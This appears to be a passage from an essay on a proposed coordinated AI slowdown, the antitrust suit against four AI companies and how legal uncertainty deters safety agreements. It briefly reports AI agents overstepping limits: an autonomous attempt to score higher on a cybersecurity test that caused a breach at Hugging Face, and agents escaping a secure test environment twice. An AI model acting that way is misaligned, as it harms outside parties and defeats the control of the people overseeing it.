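Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

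Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable by slowing improvement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as evidence that the agreement began earlier. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

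The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for rules. They argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility and genuine progress, which is plausible only if careless companies suffer heavily from customers' reactions or their own failures. There is some evidence that companies react to failures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach happened during an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune, OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents escaped a secure test environment a second time. A failure can therefore make a leading company pause training without any agreement, but the first pause did not prevent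 the second escape.

The suit, like competition law in general, leaves the profit ranking unchanged but makes it more expensive for companies to change the ranking by agreement. In the two-company game that illustrated Davidson's argument, an agreement to keep human control is worth 2 a year to each company. If each expects the agreement to bring legal costs of more than 2 a year, neither will sign. Fear of a suit can deter them even if a court would not rule against them. Lawfare's contributor argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, both real and perceived, already discourages AI companies from working together on safety.

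Companies can lawfully reduce the uncertainty by asking the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which, according to an article in ProMarket, says whether officials intend to challenge a planned collaboration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out. In February 2026, the department and the Federal Trade Commission also began asking for views on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. Such guidance could help American companies agree, but it would not bind developers in China, and the rivalry between states gives the US government a reason to be cautious about any slowdown that covers only American companies.
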